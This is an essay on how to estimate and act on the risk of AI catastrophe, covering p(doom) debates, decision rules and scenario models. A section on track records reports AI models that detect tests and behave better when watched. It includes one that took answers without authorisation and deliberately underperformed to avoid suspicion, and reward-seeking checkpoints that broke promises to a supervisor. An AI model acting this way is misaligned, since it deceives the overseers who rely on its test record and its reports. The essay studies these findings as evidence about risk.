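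How much warning people would get depends on how quickly AI passes through the human range. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), written by a group from MIRI that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI tends to pass through it quickly. Its example is Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If science and military planning follow the same course, systems near human level will exist too briefly to leave much of a record. But Go may be a poor guide to these fields, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, while many scientific experiments take months and wars can't be repeated.

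### When a system can influence its own record

The statistics for clean records treat every trial as having the same chance of disaster, so they rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching, as an earthquake fault does. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Its record would then show only how it behaves when it detects that it is being observed.

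A made-up example shows how much safety tests lose their value when a system can recognise them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous tendency, and that a system with this tendency would reveal it in 5% of tests. If 100 tests reveal nothing, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.07%. Now suppose that a dangerous system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but still reveals the tendency in 5% of the others. The same 100 results lower the chance only to 6.3%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the developers run.

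Current models already do some of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, collects examples. Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading a model's written reasoning does not always expose such behaviour. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs in about 5% of sampled episodes that the model was tracking how its work would be graded, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

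### Reward-seeking across one training run

Højmark and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether a model's behaviour changes as training continues. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can learn to do what its developers intend, or it can learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, so no amount of ordinary testing can tell them apart.

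The researchers separated them by changing the information that the models recalled and acted on. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. They measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. They didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because models can spot that kind of test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 spotted it and wrote its code to suit the user.

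They first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most comparisons, though the model trained to please users often still favoured the grader. They then applied it to four saved checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The preferences tested were trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents gave two of those other parties conflicting preferences, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. The later models had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

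A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
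| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The gap also widened in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

The honesty column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a track record. Broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so a tester who saw only those results would conclude that training had made the model more honest. But the same late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded something else. Its good record depended on what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

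This is evidence that good behaviour at one stage of training, or under one set of expectations, may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that behaviour changes suddenly, because the coding-style measure tended to rise over the four checkpoints, so a developer tracking it would have had some warning. The rise was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations.

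The study covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the trained model broadly with the original to rule this out. They also needed many attempts to get the method working, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model might mean only that the documents were poor. More capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs. People could still retrain or switch off every checkpoint, so the experiment could not show what happens when they no longer can.

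### Intermediate cases

If capability rises gradually, each generation of AI will supply a track record for the next, and people will only have to extrapolate a short way at each step. Carlsmith (2025) defends a plan of this kind in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticises one of the book's central arguments. Developers would control each generation's motives and options well enough to use its work safely, including its work on making the next generation safe. Carlsmith argues that an AI with motives alien to people can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers need a superintelligence to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, but they do not need to give it human values at the first attempt. A near predecessor's behaviour in similar situations would be useful evidence of how it will behave.

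Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still holds to some extent if AI progress is gradual. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that people cannot correct. It will probably behave well if its predecessors behaved well because of their motives. But if they did so only because misbehaviour would have failed, the first system that could succeed at misbehaving will also be the first with a reason to act differently. The record up to that point would be the same in both cases. Intermediate systems are therefore most useful as evidence if researchers can find out why they behave well, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do with o3.

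### Precedents for the separate mechanisms

Many of the individual steps in stories about AI takeover have happened before. Francisco Pizarro and a few hundred men captured the Inca emperor and brought down a state of millions that civil war and disease had already weakened. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes and commanding an army across much of India. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while sending false readings to the operators, so the breakdowns looked like ordinary wear. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

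These cases make the mechanisms harder to dismiss as science fiction. They also count against the strongest version of the discontinuity argument, because if conquests and computer worms are evidence about superintelligence, the past is some guide to it. But the cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often a small, capable group takes over a larger society. Estimating that would also require counting the expeditions that failed and the trading companies that only traded. No single case contains the whole sequence, either. Pizarro did not have to escape from the control of the people he conquered, and Stuxnet had human designers who chose its target.

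### From no low estimate to a high one

The discontinuity argument removes a reason for a low estimate of harm without supplying a reason for a high one. Let *c* be the probability that past limits on harm continue to hold, *r* the probability of catastrophe if they do, and *q* the probability of catastrophe if they do not. The overall probability is then

*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

The historical record can help estimate only *r*, the probability of harm if the old limits hold. Suppose someone is 80% confident that they will hold and puts *r* at 0.1%. If *q*, the probability of harm if the limits break, is 1%, the total probability of harm is about 0.3%, but if *q* is 90%, the total is about 18%. Anyone arguing for a low total has to show that a break is very unlikely or would probably be harmless, while a high total requires an argument for a high *q*.

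Bensinger and colleagues argue for a high *q*. They claim that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. They conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome with anything like current methods. Each claim needs its own support, which often comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any agent will seek resources and protect itself.

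Arepo (2026), a self-described non-expert, attacks that thesis in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, which have rarely come true, and suspects that it is defined too vaguely to have predicted anything. A defender could choose a different comparison and answer that physicists predicted radio waves before anyone had produced them. But that prediction came from exact equations, which left little doubt about what would count as success, and instrumental convergence has nothing comparable.

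In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that no observation could refute its story. This objection is serious for anyone who counts bad behaviour in current models as a warning but good behaviour as no evidence. If finding reward-seeking in o3 raises the estimate of danger, a careful search that finds none must lower it, at least slightly. Someone who believes in the discontinuity can accept this and still hold that the effect is small, but to be consistent they must discount alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

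Some critics doubt that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions the book's reasoning about AI as though it had desires of its own. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a similar objection in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, arguing that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now classes those arguments as "layer-1" objections, the ones that occur to people first and already have standard answers. One answer is that the danger depends on what a system does, whatever its inner life. For example, Højmark and colleagues could measure how far o3's behaviour followed the grader without settling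 whether o3 wanted anything.

Gowers stopped relying on first-layer objections but did not adopt the book's conclusion. Gowers read the book within a day and found it better than expected, but remains too uncertain to recommend any position on the size of the risk. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* expresses similar uncertainty, with its anonymous writer more worried than before but "really just not sure".

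People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how likely and how bad the outcome would be. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an exchange over that book, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition. Bensinger and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has given both 10% within 20 years and more than 50%. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* says AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided on whether humanity would die out as a result. The review adds that even mildly different accounts of how a takeover would happen imply different research and policies.

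Gowers has nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This estimate is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or 50%, but it requires some way of knowing that the work lowers the risk at all.

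## The case that no current probability should guide policy

On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). He called the risk from present models low and, GDN Online noted, did not say how AI might kill everyone. The next day, the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to the radio station Gaydio.

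Two years earlier, in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not use numbers like Hubinger's, because nobody can justify any particular figure well enough to act on it. Their argument does not depend on the risk being small.

### Different events under one name

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often with no agreed definition or date. Estimates range from 0% to 99.99%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* attributes the low figure to the investor Marc Andreessen, and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) attributes the high one to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

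Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. Wright notes in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) that Hubinger once put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure is compatible with the new one, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive and the older figure, as Wright reports it, has no ten-year limit. Bove reported in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over and many or most people die. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", while Geoffrey Hinton puts extinction at 10% to 20%. Because these estimates cover different outcomes, averaging them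 would not give the probability of any one outcome.

Hinton, who has given a figure himself, told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. Yann LeCun, who is much less worried, also calls any figure a wild guess. Some critics go further and treat the warnings as marketing before AI companies sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared. That may well be true, but sincere people can still give numbers based on little evidence.

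### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic of a probability. One is induction from past cases, which they reject here because they think the proposed reference classes are too unlike superintelligence to provide a number. They accept, though, that people can learn qualitative lessons from past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs.

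A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them, and that the rest of his behaviour is predictable. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe, which depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation an artificial general intelligence would need by assuming that it would use about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

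That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this judgement must also rest on past cases or a theory, and that calling it subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining it. A forecaster could instead cite a record of accurate forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can measure skill at predicting events this rare. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

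Cosmos Institute proposes judging a number by whether evidence could show it to be wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Had he doubled the figure, people could have found the mistake in the registers. A p(doom) of 30% is consistent with both a good outcome and a bad one. But this is true of any single probability, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. People can check weather forecasts because there are thousands of them, so the objection is really about the lack of similar cases. New evidence can also change a p(doom). *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports that the figure was 3.38% about a year earlier. Nobody can check whether the evidence justified a fivefold increase, or the two decimal places.

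### In defence of numbers

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events. If experts tell a space agency that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, its planners will want to know whether that means 5% or 25%, because the answer might change how they spend their money. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, which could mean 2% or 40%.

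Alexander also holds the Bayesian view that people can state a probability however little they know. On this view, the probability describes how likely each outcome is, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they argue that policy depends on the information Alexander leaves out. They cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two identical estimates can call for different decisions. A town might build a wall if an engineer derives a 10% chance of flooding from a century of river levels, but it might do better to install a river gauge if the 10% is one resident's hunch.

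Alexander replies that even a lightly held opinion is clearest as a number. He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to say 50%. This is doubtful, because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. Someone who counted extinction, permanent loss of control and everything else as three outcomes would give each a third. But Alexander is right that people who reject 50% must think they know something, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world.

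Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to find some numbers more plausible than others. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic, which implies something near 0.015%. They are commenting on the label rather than estimating the risk, but it is hard to see why an optimist's figure should be that low unless the available evidence can rule some values out.

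Alexander offers to say "shmrobability" if critics dislike the word "probability", provided that people keep using the numbers in the same way. Cosmos Institute replies that a new word doesn't resolve the objection. It argues that nobody should multiply the number by the value of eight billion lives if it is rough shorthand, and that the number must meet the standards for serious policy inputs if it is used as one.

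### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government owes people an explanation when it limits what they may do. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who would benefit from those models would lose those benefits now because of a speculative future danger, and if the estimate of that danger came from a forecaster's intuition, they would have no reasoning to examine or dispute.

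People who take the danger seriously sometimes make a similar complaint. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against multiplying a small probability by a vast loss. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability makes AI the most important problem. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. They fear such a calculation could lead governments to stop AI development because of a probability that no method supports.

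The comparison with Pascal works for a one-in-a-million chance. It works less well for Hubinger's 10% because, as Axios points out, almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If the 10% estimate is sound, multiplying probability by loss is ordinary prudence, so critics have to argue that the estimate is unsound.

### Forecasts and decisions

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks why people make forecasts. Some forecasts are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successes heavily, though his method didn't work especially well. Forecasts do help people make decisions where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather.

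Even an accurate forecast can leave out what a decision depends on. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that learned that p(doom) was exactly 10% could not tell from that figure whether to secure biology laboratories, restrict the training of large models or do something else.

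A government also wouldn't know what assumptions about its own actions went into the figure. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that people can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, since companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that customers want. Two people who agree about the technology may therefore give different numbers because one expects governments to respond vigorously. If a government did less because of the lower number, that number would no longer hold, since it depended on a vigorous response.

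Harford also complains that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. That complaint is hard to defend without some view of how likely each risk is, and numbers are useful for comparing them.

### Uncertainty in both directions

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticizes the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". He attributes it to a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring. If someone listed a hundred things the aliens might do, the chance that they kill everyone would not become 1%, because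 the length of the list depends on who writes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, though they don't argue that AI is safe because its risk is unknown. Another reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that people sometimes know that a measure increases a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But that would still take evidence about what causes AI catastrophe, the same kind of evidence they find lacking when others estimate its probability.

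Alexander's own numbers give some support to their doubts. He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% in one of the two essays and 20% in the other.

### One choice at three levels of risk

A government that sets aside every estimate must still decide whether to adopt a measure, and either choice makes sense only at some levels of risk. To illustrate which levels with an invented example, suppose governments value a life at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and are considering two measures. Mandatory testing of new models would cost $50 billion, prevent $60 billion of ordinary harm such as cyberattacks, and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. A ten-year halt to training more powerful models would cost $20 trillion in lost benefits and cut the risk by half. The table gives the net benefit of each measure compared with doing nothing, in trillions of dollars.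 In the last row, the halt instead raises the risk by a tenth because less careful developers continue in secret.

| Measure | Risk 0.01% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | +0.09 | +8 | +80 |
| Halt that halves the risk | −19.6 | +20 | +380 |
| Halt that backfires | −20.1 | −28 | −100 |

Someone who maximises expected value would choose the halt over testing if the halt works and the risk is above about 0.6%. A government that rejects the halt because of its cost is therefore acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if no official states a number. But if it rejects the halt because it doubts that the halt would work, or because it thinks people have a right to build these systems, its decision doesn't imply any particular level of risk.

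Someone unsure of the risk can still do this calculation, because it uses only the average of the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. A person who gives 0.01% fifteen chances in sixteen of being right, and Hubinger's 10% the remaining one, has an average just high enough to favour the halt. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry, since a high estimate can decide the outcome even for people who think it is probably wrong.

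Precaution replaces the average with a rule about which dangers deserve a response. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that a risk is credible if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. It concludes that AI calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but leaves open what form they should take. This rule still needs a rough probability, but of the technology's arrival rather than of extinction. A stricter version would forbid anything that might cause extinction, however unlikely. It would require the halt even if the chance of extinction were 0.01%, but it would also forbid the halt if halting might itself lead to extinction, so it can't settle whether to halt.

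Other rules take a range of probabilities and don't require anyone to weight the values inside it. One such rule picks the measure with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a measure achieves and what the best measure would have achieved. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% and the halt works, the maximum regret is about $20 trillion for the halt and $300 trillion for testing, so the rule favours the halt. If the range stopped at 1%, the maximum regret for testing would fall to $12 trillion, and the rule would favour testing. People who refuse to agree on a single probability would therefore still have to argue about the top of the range.

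Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense under many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Testing meets this standard because it would be worth doing even if the risk were zero. But a policy can meet the standard and still be far from enough. If testing removed only 10% of the danger, nine-tenths would remain. A policy should also be a good one if the risk turns out to be high.

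The difference between the last two rows is larger than any change in the risk estimate could produce. A higher risk strengthens the case for a halt if the halt would work, and the case against it if the halt would backfire. Evidence about what a halt would do could therefore matter more than a better estimate of p(doom).

### Acting before the evidence arrives

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to act. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. More than 100 experts contributed to the report. It treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity,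 but gives no probability for it and recommends no policy.

Companies have tried to settle the timing of safeguards with if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific measures if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. They could make this decision with a test result and a plan made in advance, without knowing the probability of a biological attack.

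Companies' promises to act once a test reveals a dangerous ability work only if the test reveals it in time, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies have kept earlier ones unevenly. Choosing the result that triggers action also requires a judgement about how much danger is tolerable. Developers seldom state that level as a number, whereas regulators of aircraft and nuclear power often do.

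Governments can limit the harm from acting early by choosing measures they can reverse. Cosmos Institute notes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic. It recommends funding several approaches at once, starting with the cheapest reversible ones and requiring visible milestones before spending more. Reversibility favours caution about AI to some extent, because a halt, unlike extinction, can be reversed. But a country that falls behind during a halt may not catch up afterwards.

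Better evidence would help on almost any view of the risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that improving the evidence is itself a safeguard, and that policymakers should read the current findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". But governments can't gather this evidence without access to the models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to Gaydio. Anthropic declined to comment.

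### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit what others may do. They therefore examine why estimates of catastrophic risk might be too high and set aside why they might be too low. One reason they might be too high is that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that belief also makes catastrophe seem more plausible. They say that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

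Defenders of precaution put the burden of proof on developers. Anyone who builds a superintelligence exposes everyone else to whatever it does, and few of them have agreed to it. The principle that the state must justify its restrictions does not obviously allow a company to impose a risk of death without justification. Drug companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it, and on this view AI companies should too. But according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A strict version of this burden would therefore ban new systems until someone could give such assurances.

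People who reason by expected value don't place the burden of proof on either side by default. Anyone who wants to influence the decision has to offer an estimate and defend it, including those who think the risk is close to zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of transmission between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, but the doctors treated "no" as an answer that needed no support.

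The burden of proof can also rise with a measure's cost and irreversibility. Testing would then need little evidence, and a ten-year halt would need far more than Hubinger's post. But in the worked example, advocates of a halt would have to show only that the risk is above 0.6% and that a halt would halve it, not that the risk is 10%.

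## The case for building estimates from scenarios and models

People who build estimates from scenarios accept that superintelligence has no track record, and many distrust a bare p(doom) as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They therefore divide the estimate into steps on the way to catastrophe and give each step a probability, so that others can see which step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. Some steps may also resemble past events, even though the whole sequence has never happened.

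In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building traces how a source of danger leads to harm, and risk estimation gives each scenario a likelihood and a severity. They think both are needed, because estimators who skip the scenarios will miss ways that harm could occur, and scenarios without estimates don't help anyone choose between precautions. They also say this kind of modelling contributed to safety gains in nuclear power and aviation.

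### How analysts estimate an event that has never happened

Analysts first list the ways a disaster could happen, then split each one into steps they can judge separately. Engineers do this with diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

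Each step needs a conditional probability, which is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood that disables both, both fail about one time in 900.

Analysts are unsure of each probability, so they use ranges instead of single figures. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of estimates.

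### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith applied this method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first circulated in 2021. The report concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each step by 2070, along with two invented alternatives that differ from it by ten percentage points (five for the last step, because a probability cannot exceed 100%).

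| Step, given the ones above it | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
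| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.7%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could say with confidence whether a step like the third should be given 40% or 50%, but small differences at every step change the total by a factor of seven. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% about a year later. Outside reviewers who worked through the same steps gave totals ranging from far below 1% to more than 75%.

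The table also shows why analysts need to carry the uncertainty in each step through to the total. If the lower and higher columns are equally likely to be right, the average for each step is Carlsmith's figure. Multiplying those averages gives 5.1%, but the average of the two totals is 7.2%. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer whenever someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others.

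With this method, a forecaster can revise one step in light of new evidence without redoing the rest. For example, someone who now treats the first two steps as certain after watching AI progress since 2021, but keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets an estimate of 9.9%.

Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power, and leaving out other pathways makes an estimate of the overall risk too low. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that people cause an existential catastrophe by using AI as a weapon, and a 3% chance that they gradually hand over control and can never take it back. If the three pathways are independent, the combined risk is 9.8%, nearly double Carlsmith's figure.

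Leaving a safeguard out of a model makes the estimated risk too high. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include failure to recover as a separate step between a civilisation-wide disaster and an existential catastrophe, because people live in many places and some could survive and rebuild. They argue that every step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could cause severe disruption is not proof that it could cause extinction. They trace the pathways to extinction but decline to estimate its probability.

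Yudkowsky has a different complaint, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won. The later probabilities should have been higher, because a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Trump's win alone doesn't discredit the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

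Carlsmith's fifth step is hard to judge for the same reason. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them. But it would also alarm governments, which might act much more forcefully. The right conditional probability could therefore be much higher or lower than the one that seems natural today.

### Losses that nobody has imagined

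*Dark Speculation* (2025), by political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, proposes a way to find missing pathways to catastrophe. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on the first group make the mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. The paper proposes that one team keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios, which moves events from the third group to the second, while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each one is.

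Their mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time *t* are

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>,

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the chance of another doesn't depend on when the last one happened. If the average loss is *ξ*, the expected loss per year is *λξ*, the insurer's frequency multiplied by severity. Analysts can calculate both from the record for observed events, but the underwriters have to supply them for imagined ones.

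Carpenter and colleagues add the two sources together to get what they call the process-knowable risk estimate:

*λ*<sub>observed</sub> *ξ*<sub>observed</sub> + *λ*<sub>imagined</sub> *ξ*<sub>imagined</sub>.

They compare this estimate with that of an analyst who does not speculate systematically but still notices a share *π* of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is lower by (1 − *π*) *λ*<sub>imagined</sub> *ξ*<sub>imagined</sub>. If *π* is zero, the analyst uses only observed losses.

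Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has caused two catastrophes in ten years, at an average cost of $3 billion each, so the observed loss is $0.6 billion a year. The scenario team adds a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion and a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion. The underwriters put their yearly chances at 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, which adds $2 billion and $5 billion to the annual estimate, for a total of $7.6 billion. An analyst who identifies only a fifth of the $7 billion in added risk would estimate $2 billion a year.

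The paper calls the $5.6 billion gap a bias, but it measures that bias against its own estimate, not the true risk. If the pandemic's real chance is 1 in 100,000, these three sources cost $2.65 billion a year. The analyst who neglected most of the scenarios is then wrong by $0.65 billion, and the one who took them all seriously is wrong by almost $5 billion. Speculation therefore improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figures are accurate enough. The paper grants that underwriters will make errors when estimating losses but assumes that these errors average out to zero, which is the assumption most in doubt when nobody can check a figure against an outcome.

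Carpenter and his co-authors consider the risk that underwriters will exaggerate. One inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban a technology without good reason, and they find this more likely early on, when there are few other scenarios to dilute it. Their main safeguard is keeping the two teams separate, so that the underwriters have no stake in a frightening story. This works if underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disaster grows, but the paper only assumes that they will.

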